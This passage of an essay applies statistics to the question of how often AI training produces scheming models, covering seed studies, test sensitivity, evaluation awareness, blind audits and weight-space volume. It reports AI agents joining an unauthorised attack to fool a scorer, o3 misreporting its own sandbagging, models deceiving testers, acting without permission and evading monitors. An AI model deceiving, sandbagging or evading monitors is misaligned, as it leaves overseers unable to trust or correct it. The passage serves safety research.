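A Beta(25, 75) prior is equivalent to having seen 25 schemers in 100 runs. Ten runs without a schemer lower the estimated rate from 25% to 25/110, or 22.7%. A Beta(0.25, 0.75) prior has the same mean but only the weight of a single run, so the same ten runs lower the estimate to 0.25/11, or 2.3%.

Beta(0.25, 0.75) also puts more than half its weight on values of p below 10% or above 90%. It suits someone who suspects that recipes tend to produce schemers either nearly always or hardly ever. Under a Beta(a, b) prior, the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same recipe is 1/(a + b + 1), which is 0.5 for Beta(0.25, 0.75) and about 0.01 for Beta(25, 75).

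| Belief before any runs | Chance of ten clean runs | Chance that the next run is a schemer, after ten clean runs | The same chance, after one run that was a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe decides | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Beta(0.25, 0.75) | 45% | 2.3% | 62.5% |
| Beta(25, 75) | 6.5% | 22.7% | 25.7% |
| Independent runs, p known to be 25% | 5.6% | 25% | 25% |

The last column matters to a laboratory that catches a schemer and wonders whether to train again with a new seed. If the runs are independent, the new model will be harmless three times in four. If the recipe determines the outcome, the new model will be another schemer, and the laboratory has to change the recipe.

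The 2.3% estimate is an average over possible values of p, and rare schemers remain quite possible. Under Beta(0.25, 0.75), the probability that p exceeds 1% is 72% before the ten runs and still 39% after them.

McCoy, Linzen and Frank (2018) found that small networks can show either pattern, depending on the type of network. Nobody has comparable data for scheming, so for now people have to use their judgement to choose a row of the table.

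### Small changes to the setup

If a laboratory changes anything before training its next model, it is using a new recipe, and results from seeds of the old recipe may not predict what the new one produces. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* distinguishes two relevant properties. Variance across runs is how much the final models differ when only the seed changes. Sensitivity to the setup is how much they differ after a small change in training, such as when two laboratories build language models with broadly the same architecture and approach but different implementation details. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the two properties go together, but they acknowledge that they have no proof and that the properties could vary separately.

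If all the seeds of a recipe agree but small changes to the recipe alter the result, thirty clean runs would be reassuring about that recipe but provide almost no evidence about the next version. Liu and colleagues' random-label experiment came close to this. Seeds agreed closely under each of their two recipes, but training the network on random labels first made it far less accurate. That was a large change to the recipe, but its effect could not have been predicted from the agreement between seeds.

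In the opposite case, runs differ from seed to seed, but similar recipes all have about the same p. Laboratories could then pool their seeds into one large sample.

Hebbar and Hubinger wanted researchers to find out which of these worlds we live in, and they listed eight questions for experiments. Two concern the properties above, and for more capable models they would particularly like to know whether deceptiveness and goals vary between runs. They also asked:

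- whether models that differ fall into distinct groups or along a spectrum
- whether a model stays in its group when researchers push its weights slightly towards another
- whether anyone can pause training halfway and predict how the model will turn out
- how strongly a small early intervention, such as a little human feedback, affects the final model
- whether the structures that a model learns early survive to the end
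- whether a fixed property such as simplicity shows which of two solutions is more likely, without following training step by step.

A counting argument needs something like a yes to the last question, since it tries to predict where training ends without following its course.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that it is harder to show that training runs agree than that they differ. Two runs that clearly differ show that the outcome depends on chance or detail, but to show the opposite, researchers would have to establish that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. The commenter also doubted that a single answer holds for all of machine learning, and suggested treating path dependence as something developers might choose when they design a training process.

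That choice could involve a trade-off. If all of a recipe's runs agreed, researchers could examine one model closely and apply the findings to the rest. But Hebbar and Hubinger associate this kind of consistency with late changes in training that destroy and replace earlier structures, and if those changes occur, a reassuring result from halfway through training might not hold for the finished model. They leave open whether consistency between runs conflicts with consistency over time.

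Uncertainty about the recipe also affects how a laboratory should use its training runs. With ten runs, it could train ten seeds of one recipe or one seed each of ten slightly different recipes. If the recipe determines whether a run produces a schemer, ten seeds of one recipe will all give the same result and provide no more information than one seed. If none of the ten variants produced a schemer, the laboratory could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 26% of such variants do, provided the ten were a fair sample of the variants it might use.

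### Seeds of a smaller or older model

Training thousands of runs is practical only for small models, and results from a small model's seeds may not apply to a large model. The large model has a different recipe, because its size is different and developers often also change the data, the settings and the later stages of training. Zhao and colleagues found in their grammar experiment that size alone can change how runs turn out.

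For scheming there is a further obstacle, which the requirements in Carlsmith's report make clear. Let A stand for the model's understanding of its own training, G for a goal reaching beyond the episode, and I for seeking reward as a way to gain power for that goal. The per-run probability of a schemer is then

$$p=\Pr(A)\times\Pr(G\mid A)\times\Pr(I\mid A,G).$$

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a fully developed form of A in an imagined model called Alex. Alex can reason very well about being a machine-learning model, about how people designed and trained it, and about their psychology. An image classifier can do none of this, so its Pr(A) is zero. Its p is therefore also zero, whatever the other two factors would be in a more capable model.

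The classifier was therefore certain to come out clean, whether or not a later, larger model will scheme. Ten thousand clean classifiers put a tight bound on p for the classifier's recipe, but they do not change the probability that the larger model will scheme.

Smaller models can still help researchers study the ingredients of scheming separately, as Carlsmith recommends. He suggests training models that don't yet have situational awareness on episodes of different lengths, then testing how far into the future their goals extend. The models would need enough sense of time to weigh some gold coins now against more later. Repeating such an experiment with many seeds would let researchers estimate how often long-term goals arise in such models.

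The formula requires a slightly different frequency, that of such goals in models that understand their situation. The two frequencies might be close if goals form first and persist as the model learns about its training, one of the routes to scheming that Carlsmith considers. If understanding its situation changes the model's goals, the frequencies might be very different.

Recent language models are a closer comparison than image classifiers. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* discusses DeepSeek r1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It has extensive knowledge of AI training, can reason through many steps and sometimes exploits flaws in its rewards, yet its written reasoning shows no trace of scheming in ordinary training. Partly for this reason, the essay puts the probability of scheming at roughly 15%, down from roughly 25%,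 which is a guess at what its author would have thought in 2022. This estimate is for the first AIs that could speed up alignment research tenfold, and it accounts for precautions developers might take.

That is a modest change in the odds, equivalent to evidence that favours "no scheming" by about 1.9 to one. The essay bases it on how developers train such models, not on a count of clean seeds. Pre-training on human text makes benign, human-like reasoning the default, and the same weights produce both the short answers and the long reasoning, so good behaviour in one is likely to carry over to the other. Reinforcement learning mostly teaches tricks for particular kinds of problem, which have little to do with scheming. These claims concern a family of recipes, so they apply to later models to the extent that developers keep using similar methods. According to the essay, things could change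 if companies adopt much stranger forms of training, and its conclusions about vastly superhuman systems hardly change.

A commenter on the essay objected that an experimental OpenAI model had reasoned at length about what its reward might be, and that its awareness of its situation had increased dramatically during reinforcement learning. The author replied that the examples came from test environments with prompts that pushed the model towards such behaviour. Still, if one stage of training can raise awareness that much, seeds trained without that stage would be weak evidence about a model trained with it.

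### Copies of a model are not extra runs

The number of AI systems in use can make the evidence look much larger than it is. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

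Nearly all of these agents were instances of two models. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, though they could not rule out a small contribution from others. OpenAI also describes a single research model as the main driver of the incident.

If each of the two model names refers to one set of weights, the 1,200 agents come from two training runs. Those runs may not be fully independent, because the two models may share an earlier stage of training, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the research model.

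As far as anyone knows, the agents were not schemers in Carlsmith's sense. Their main aim seems to have been to fool their task's automated scorer. Suppose, though, that a perfect test had found no schemer among 1,200 such agents. Counting each agent as a run would put p below 0.25%. But the agents came from two models, and two runs without a schemer only show that p is below about 78%. Even that bound assumes both models came from the same recipe.

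Copies do help to measure how one particular model behaves. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. This is good evidence of what those two models tend to do in that situation, though it is less precise than 533 separate trials because the agents were reading each other's messages and assigning each other work. It is almost no evidence of how often the same training with other seeds would produce models that behave this way.

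Fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained model are an intermediate case, because they are fine-tuned separately but share one pre-training run. The random effects of pre-training are the same for all of them, so in a study of such models those effects count as part of the recipe. This can hide most of the variation, as the experiment with 43 pre-training seeds showed.

### A thousand runs across the industry

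If each run has a 0.1% chance of producing a schemer, 1,000 independent runs have about a 63% chance of producing at least one, the same as 100 runs with a 1% chance each.

Now suppose that all 1,000 runs use one recipe, and that there is a 0.1% chance that this recipe always produces schemers. The chance of getting any schemers is then 0.1%, but in that case all 1,000 runs produce them. The expected number of schemers is one in both cases.

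| Belief about p, each with a mean of 0.1% | Chance of at least one schemer in 1,000 runs | Average number of schemers if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, p known | 63% | 1.6 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 50% | 2 |
| Beta(0.001, 0.999) | 0.7% | 134 |
| The recipe decides | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The most worrying row depends on how much harm a lone schemer could do. If honest models can help people catch a schemer before it does serious damage, one among 1,000 may be manageable, and the greater danger is the rare case where all the models scheme. If one schemer could do irreparable harm, perhaps by stealing its own weights, the 63% chance of at least one schemer is worse.

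Real developers use related but different recipes, so their situation is probably between the extremes. Suppose there are 20 recipes with 50 runs each, and each recipe independently has a 0.1% chance of always producing schemers. The chance that at least one recipe is bad is about 2%, and in that case there would usually be 50 schemers. If the recipes are so similar that either all of them produce schemers or none do, the chance falls to 0.1%, but all 1,000 models would be schemers.

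According to Hebbar and Hubinger, if a model's motives depend on fine details of training, a recipe that is safe at one laboratory may fail at another, and laboratories might have to copy each other's procedures very exactly. They think motives are probably more sensitive to such details than abilities are, in which case a careless copy could produce a model that works well but has different aims. They also mention a more hopeful possibility, that motives and abilities depend on the same details. A copying error bad enough to change a model's aims would then also harm its performance.

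### Examining the deployed model directly

A developer might reply that none of this matters once training is over, because users will deal with one set of weights. That model either is a schemer or is not, and the developer can examine it instead of training others like it.

The reply is strong if the test is good at detecting schemers. If a test detects nine schemers in ten and never flags an honest model, a developer who starts at 25% should drop to about 3% when the model passes. Ten more clean training runs would lower the estimate of someone with the Beta(25, 75) prior only to 22.7%. But if the test detects only one schemer in ten, a pass lowers the 25% only to 23%.

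The result also depends on the developer's estimate before the examination. A model that passes the better test has about a 3% chance of being a schemer if the developer started at 25%, and about a 0.1% chance if the developer started at 1%. Seed studies and arguments about how the recipe works could both help the developer choose a starting estimate. A developer who has not decided whether to use a recipe, or a government that worries about everybody's models, has no finished model to examine and needs some estimate of p.

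The reply therefore depends mainly on whether the test would catch a schemer. Carlsmith warns that a schemer would interfere with attempts to understand its motives. A lab cannot avoid this problem by training more seeds, because it must examine each new model with the same tests.

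## Whether a schemer would be recognised if a run produced one

If a schemer passes every test, its run still counts as clean. The strength of the evidence from clean runs therefore depends on the tests' sensitivity, s, which is the probability that they flag a schemer when there is one.

### Clean runs under imperfect tests

A laboratory finds a schemer only if training produces one and the tests then catch it. The chance of both in a single run is ps, so n runs all come out clean with probability (1 − ps)^n. Since p and s appear only as a product, the clean runs put a limit on the product:

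$$ps\le 1-0.05^{1/n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s}.$$

If the tests catch every schemer, 50 runs with no detections put the chance that a run produces a schemer below 5.8%, at 95% confidence. If the tests catch only one schemer in five, the same result allows that chance to be as high as 29%.

| Sensitivity of the tests | 95% upper bound on p after 50 clean runs | Clean runs needed to put p below 1% |
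|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8% | 299 |
| 80% | 7.3% | 373 |
| 50% | 11.6% | 598 |
| 20% | 29% | 1,497 |
| 5% | none | 5,990 |
| 0% | none | no number is enough |

If a test detects 5% of schemers, fifty passing runs give no upper bound on how often training produces one, because all fifty would pass 7.7% of the time even if every run produced a schemer.

The table assumes that the tests have a separate, independent chance of catching each schemer. This is optimistic, because a laboratory applies the same tests to every model, and schemers from one recipe may all pass for the same reason. Suppose the laboratory thinks its tests are equally likely to catch every schemer or none, and that p is equally likely to be 25% or zero. Fifty clean runs are certain if p is zero, and still about 50% likely if p is 25%, because the tests may not work. The laboratory should therefore lower its probability that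 p is 25% from one half to one third, and further clean runs can't push it below one third without better evidence about the tests.

### False alarms

Tests can also flag models that are not schemers. If they do this at a rate f, the share of schemers among flagged models is

$$\Pr(\text{schemer}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose 0.1% of runs produce a schemer, the tests catch 80% of schemers, and they wrongly flag 1% of other models. Then 100,000 runs would produce 100 schemers, and the tests would flag 80 of them. The tests would also flag 999 of the other 99,900 models, so only about 7% of the flagged models would be schemers.

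A single flag in a small seed study is therefore hard to interpret. At these rates, a study of 50 runs has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one harmless model and a 4% chance of flagging a schemer. A confirmed schemer among thirty runs would be evidence against Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1%. An unconfirmed flag would be much weaker evidence, since about a quarter of thirty-run studies would flag at least one harmless model.

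If a second test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, a model that failed both would have an 86% chance of being a schemer. But the same harmless oddity might make a model fail both tests, and then the second failure would add little evidence.

### How screening changes the mix

Developers also use tests to decide which models to release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had shown more deception than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreporting what it had or had not done. It had also gone ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed the decision.

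The tests caught the failures in this case, but those failures were visible. A schemer would try to pass the same tests, and rejecting models with visible faults can raise the share of schemers among the remaining models.

Suppose 1,000 runs produce 10 schemers, which pass every test, and 990 other models, 40% of which fail. The laboratory discards 396 models and keeps 604. Schemers made up 1% of the original models, but they make up 1.7% of those it keeps. If g is the share of other models that fail, the new share is

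$$p'=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-g)},$$

which is higher than p whenever s is lower than g. If the tests also caught 40% of the schemers, the share would stay at 1%, and if they caught 90%, it would fall to about 0.2%.

Screening creates no schemers in this example, and it may well make the remaining models safer overall by removing 396 faulty ones. But a developer who keeps training models until one passes has a 1.7% chance of ending up with a schemer, up from 1% without screening. The effect grows as the tests become harder for honest models. If 99% of the honest models failed and all the schemers still passed, about half of the passing models would be schemers.

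### Whether models notice that they are in a test

A schemer could pass tests more easily if it could recognise them. Researchers can measure part of this ability by counting how often a model writes, in its reasoning before it answers, that it is being tested.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming in AI systems, did this with OpenAI in work published in September 2025. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the work, describes two saved copies of one experimental OpenAI model, from early and late in a long reinforcement learning run. The model had no safety training, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. The early copy clearly stated that it was being tested for alignment or honesty in 2% of cases, and the late copy did so in 20.6%. Remarks that the situation might be a simulation did not count. Both copies come from a single run, so they don't show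 how much the rise would vary between seeds. On the same measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 54%, and on a slightly looser one, 80%.

The main experiment trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule to finish a task. In 26 test environments that differed from the training ones, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But o3 also wrote about being tested in about 5% of cases, roughly twice as often as before. The speaker thought this might explain some of the improvement, but very probably not all of it. If a laboratory repeated this training with many seeds, a model that had become honest and one that was honest only in tests could both show almost no covert actions.

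The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they notice a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it often cheated. Starting the prompt with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

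OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a difference in the opposite direction. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar cases from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote about being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, yet did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test. What they thought the test measured seemed to matter more than whether they noticed it. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed its purpose correctly, and in 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

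A test can therefore make an ordinary model look better or worse than it is in use. A schemer would look better, because it would be trying to pass. Developers don't always report the direction of this bias for their own models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, where an automated examination of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the report gives little information about whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much.

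### Blind audits of models with planted behaviour

To measure s directly, researchers would need a set of known schemers. Nobody has a set that arose on their own, so researchers train models to have a hidden objective or habit and then ask auditors to find it.

The largest collection is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 language models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Anthropic's earlier *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

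If the sensitivity to schemers were 35.5%, fifty clean runs would be consistent with p as high as 16%. At 58.0%, they would be consistent with p as high as 10%. But the agent in AuditBench knew that every model had a planted behaviour and could name ten candidates, advantages a real auditor would lack. The collection also has no harmless models, so the results give no false-alarm rate. Success varied greatly between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent recognised an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

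Other audits have included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a team prepared five models, two of them trained to hide some of their abilities, or "sandbag", and another team tried to tell which ones were sandbagging. At its first attempt, the second team caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With more powerful tools it caught the one it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly. The first team had given the models odd but harmless habits, which caused false alarms in more than one kind of test.

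In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had more success with an easier task. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but did not train them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor who reviewed the results identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's reports and scores clearly pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually marked the incriminating transcripts of the other two correctly, but this evidence was lost in summaries and averages over thousands of transcripts.

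These samples are too small to estimate s reliably. Catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%, and catching one sandbagger out of two is compatible with anything from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say that they had too few models to estimate detection rates. To show with 95% confidence that a method catches at least 90% of a given kind of model, auditors would have to catch 29 out of 29.

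Testing more planted behaviours would not show how closely they resemble real scheming. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons its way to hiding its abilities might be easier to catch than one trained directly to hide them, because its reasoning might reveal the plan. It might also be harder to catch, if it adapts to the auditors. The detection rate for planted behaviours is therefore neither a reliable upper limit nor a reliable lower limit on the detection rate for schemers that training produces by accident.

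### Whether a schemer's reasoning would give it away

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning, and some researchers think scheming would show up there. On this view, s is already high, and the absence of scheming from these chains is good evidence that the models are not schemers.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues for this view. Serious scheming probably takes more steps of reasoning than a model can fit into the computation that produces a single word, so the model would have to write some of the plan down. DeepSeek r1's reasoning shows no scheming, and neither does that of R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason without any pressure to make its reasoning look harmless. The essay also predicts that the reasoning of ordinary models will stay readable. It gives a 70% chance that three older language models could follow the topics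 in at least 99% of the reasoning written by models trained in 2025 and 2026, excluding models that someone deliberately made harder to understand.

Some models that deceived people revealed it in their reasoning, which supports the argument. In one of Apollo's tests, o3 had to judge whether a transcript of its own earlier work showed deliberate underperformance. It wrote in its reasoning that the transcript obviously did and that nobody was monitoring its thoughts, then reported the opposite. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained wrote about its hidden goal in its reasoning during the audit.

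Such reasoning was often much harder to read than these examples suggest. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that, during about six months of access to o3's full reasoning, researchers found familiar words used in unexplained ways, sentences missing most of their connecting words, and one chain about as long as *Macbeth*. Sometimes the reasoning did not explain the action that followed. About six people spent several days reading every case that the automatic checks had flagged as covert, and they kept only those where the reasoning clearly showed an intention to deceive. Without this requirement, the rates would have been roughly twice as high. Some of the excluded cases were accidents or confusion, but others may have been deception that the written reasoning did not make clear.

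OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra can control it better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could underperform in tests without being detected by the monitors, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text.

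The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitors detect it, so the same drop could have occurred without any improvement in behaviour if the monitors had become half as sensitive. The flags alone can't rule this out, though nothing in OpenAI's results shows that it happened, since the monitors did worse mainly when the model had instructions to evade them.

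For models like R1-Zero, clean reasoning still seems fairly good evidence against scheming, because nobody had trained the reasoning to look clean and other models had openly written out their deceptive plans. It is weaker evidence for models that can keep such plans out of their reasoning. A laboratory therefore can't assume a value of s measured on one generation of models will hold for the next.

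### Rare models and rare behaviour of one model

"Rare misbehaviour" can mean that one training run in a thousand produces a bad model, or that every model misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand. If a bad model misbehaves in every conversation, the average rate is 0.1% in both cases, but testing a single model would give very different results. If every model misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand, a laboratory that runs 10,000 varied conversations with one model will almost certainly see the behaviour, about ten times on average. If one model in a thousand is bad, a laboratory that tests a randomly chosen model has a 99.9% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, whether it runs 10,000 conversations or a million.

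Researchers have developed ways to estimate the rare behaviour of a particular model without waiting for it to occur at its natural rate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probability of outputs that random sampling would almost never produce. One approach they used, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes the output more common, and then corrects for having done so:

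$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)\in A]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x)\in A]\right].$$

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues measured how likely each of a limited number of prompts was to produce a harmful response. They looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added prompts, then extrapolated to the far larger number of prompts that a released model would receive.

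Both methods vary the input but keep the model's weights fixed, so they give only one data point about p, however exact their results. The same is true of tests on many copies of one model.

The methods could still raise the sensitivity of the tests. If a schemer gives itself away in a share r of test conversations, and the laboratory would notice each time, then m independent conversations catch it with probability

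$$s=1-(1-r)^m.$$

With 2,100 conversations, about as many as in the audit of the saboteurs, the chance s that the schemer gives itself away at least once is 88% if the chance per conversation, r, is 0.1%, and 19% if r is 0.01%. Better estimates of rare behaviour would help in the second case. If the schemer never gives itself away under test conditions, r and s are both zero, however many conversations the laboratory runs.

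## Estimating how common a solution is without waiting for it to appear

Better tests help a laboratory recognise a schemer, but they don't make a rare one more likely to appear in thirty runs. Physicists and engineers often estimate the probability of events that are too rare to wait for. They calculate it directly, or they simulate the event under conditions that make it common and then correct for the change. Researchers have begun to try both methods on neural networks. If either worked for schemers, researchers could estimate how common they are among solutions even if no ordinary run had produced one.

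### Calculating probabilities for functions that no run has found

The most complete attempt so far, by Mingard and colleagues, used networks far simpler than any schemer. In the main experiment, they trained a network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images. They identified the function learned each time by the network's answers on 100 other images, and counted how often each function appeared.

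They then needed the probability that randomly drawn weights would produce each function, given that the weights fit the training images. Drawing weights until a network happened to get 10,000 images right was infeasible, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of random networks that becomes exact when the layers are infinitely wide. With it, they could sample lists of answers with little compute and approximate the probability of any particular list.

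About 10^30 functions fit the training images, yet the same few tens of them accounted for 90% of the training runs and 90% of the random draws. For a typical function among those found, the probability of reaching it by training and the probability of drawing it at random differed by less than a factor of ten.

The Gaussian process also gives probabilities for functions that never appeared in training. Mingard and colleagues wrote down lists of answers with 0 to 100 errors and calculated the probability that a random network that fits the training data would give each list. These probabilities spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude. In a case this simple, researchers can estimate how common a solution is among random weights without producing it.

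Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a conjecture that training follows the same pattern for the improbable functions, which never turned up in a million runs. Even among the functions that did appear in training, some were missed by a million random draws, and these accounted for 2.3% of the training runs. This hardly matters for explaining why networks generalise, but it matters a great deal for studying a solution that 1% of runs produce.

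Other differences came from the details of training, which have no counterpart in a random draw. Increasing the number of images per training step from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The match became much worse when 20% of the training images had random labels. Trained networks then averaged 13.4% error, and random draws averaged 5.8%. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the training runs.

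Mingard and colleagues suggest that training normally follows the random-draw probabilities because the differences between them are so large that they outweigh every other influence. Random labels make these differences smaller, so the other influences have a visible effect. By this reasoning, the share of schemers among random weights would be a good guide to how often training produces them if schemers were astronomically rarer or more common than honest models, but a poor guide if the two were within a few orders of magnitude of each other.

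A more basic obstacle is that the method defines a function by its answers on the test set. Two networks that give the same answers on 100 images count as one function, even if they would answer differently on a 101st. If a schemer and an honest model gave identical answers on the test set, the method could calculate their combined probability exactly, but not the probability of each. Researchers could add test items on which the two would differ, but they would first have to specify what a schemer would answer. Larger test sets also require far more runs. Doubling the number of items roughly squares the number of runs needed, so a million runs would become a trillion.

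### Measuring the region around a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate a trained network's local volume. This is the probability that randomly initialised weights fall in the region around the trained weights where the network's behaviour stays nearly the same.

To find the edge of this region, they move the network's weights in a straight line in a random direction and use KL divergence to measure how far its output probabilities drift from the original ones. They search for the distance at which the average drift reaches a cutoff, usually 0.01. This distance is the region's radius in that direction. They repeat the search for between 100 and 3,000 directions.

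If the network has n weights and r(u) is the radius in direction u, the volume is

$$\operatorname{vol}=c_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[r(u)^n\right],$$

where c_n depends only on n. In three dimensions this is the familiar rule that a ball's volume grows with the cube of its radius. Some radii are infinite, because a weight attached to a pixel that is blank in every image can take any value without effect. Scherlis and Belrose therefore count each point in proportion to its probability under the initial distribution, which keeps the total finite.

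Averaging over the sampled directions gives the right answer in expectation, but almost every estimate is too low by millions of orders of magnitude. This happens because each direction's contribution scales with its radius raised to the power of the number of weights. In a network with a million weights, a direction whose radius is 1% longer contributes 1.01^1,000,000, or about 10^4,321, times as much to the average. A few unusually long directions therefore make up practically the whole volume, and a random direction almost never points along one of them. Scherlis and Belrose compare the task to finding the volume of a needle by measuring it in random directions. Like a seed study, the estimate depends on something the sample nearly always misses.

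Their remedy is importance sampling, this time of directions rather than of inputs to a model. They stretch each random direction u with a matrix P, which favours directions in which the weights can move a long way without changing the network's behaviour. The optimiser already keeps information from which they can estimate P. With v = Pu, and with v̂ for v rescaled to length one, the estimate from k directions becomes

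$$\widehat{\operatorname{vol}}=\frac{c_n}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r(\hat v_i)^n}{|v_i|^n}.$$

The denominator removes the bias that the stretching introduces. The new estimates were much larger than the old ones, which makes them more accurate, because an estimate of this kind has at most a one in 10^m chance of being m orders of magnitude too high. Scherlis and Belrose treat their figures as lower bounds and say it is unclear how close these are to the true volumes.

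Scherlis and Belrose tested the method on an image classifier trained with Huang and colleagues' poison term, which made it do well on the training images and badly on others. Its local volume was smaller than that of an ordinary classifier, even when they measured the drift only on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. This suggests that volume can reveal a hidden difference between networks that give the same answers, and they hope that such estimates will eventually help to detect scheming.

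A small volume would not be enough to identify a schemer, though, because local volume also shrinks during ordinary training as a network learns more. The poisoned classifier's volume was larger than the ordinary one's for much of its training and fell below it only after about 30,000 steps.

### Why only ratios between solutions are informative

Scherlis and Belrose also applied the method to Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights. They estimate the probability of drawing it at random, to within the cutoff, as

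$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times10^{8}}},$$

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. They compare this to picking one particular atom out of the observable universe, correctly, 4.5 million times in a row.

The figure has no bearing on how likely training was to produce such a model. Any trained network of this size would have an extremely small probability of being drawn at random, but every training run produces one. The figure also depends on the cutoff. In the measurements on Pythia, the volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, so a cutoff ten times as large would raise the probability by about 15 million orders of magnitude.

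Comparing the volumes of two solutions avoids both problems, provided that the solutions share an architecture, a cutoff and a set of inputs. Learning that schemers occupy a thousandth of the volume that honest models do would be informative whatever the absolute volumes were. But to distinguish that ratio from equality, researchers would have to know each volume to within about three orders of magnitude out of 360 million. The existing estimates are lower bounds with unknown errors, and dividing one lower bound by another doesn't give a bound on the true ratio.

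### What it would take to measure the schemers' share

Researchers would first need a schemer to measure. They could train one deliberately, since the volume of a region doesn't depend on how training reached it. A model with planted behaviour would work if it fitted the ordinary training data as well as an honest model does and if its good behaviour were a strategy for gaining power. The planted models that auditors use have hidden habits or objectives, but probably few of them meet the second condition.

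Estimating how common schemers are would also require inputs on which schemers and honest models behave differently. Scherlis and Belrose measured how far Pythia's behaviour drifted on 20 passages of text. If none of the inputs gives a schemer a reason to act, the region of "nearly the same behaviour" around an honest model may include schemers.

Even a perfect measurement of one schemer's region would leave out all the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this region is 10^1,000 times smaller than the region of the only honest solution, but that there are 10^1,200 regions like it, each for a different goal. Schemers would then occupy 10^200 times more of the space than honest models. The counting argument is largely a claim about how many such regions exist, so measuring one of them cannot settle it. The measurement would give a lower bound on the schemers' total volume, but a useful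 upper bound would require a way to survey regions that nobody has found.

Finally, somebody would have to show that training reaches solutions in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose separate this question from the measurement with an equation that holds for any two kinds of solution. For schemers and honest models it reads

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{schemer})}{\Pr(\text{honest})}=\log\frac{V_{\text{schemer}}}{V_{\text{honest}}}+\log\frac{d_{\text{schemer}}}{d_{\text{honest}}}.$$

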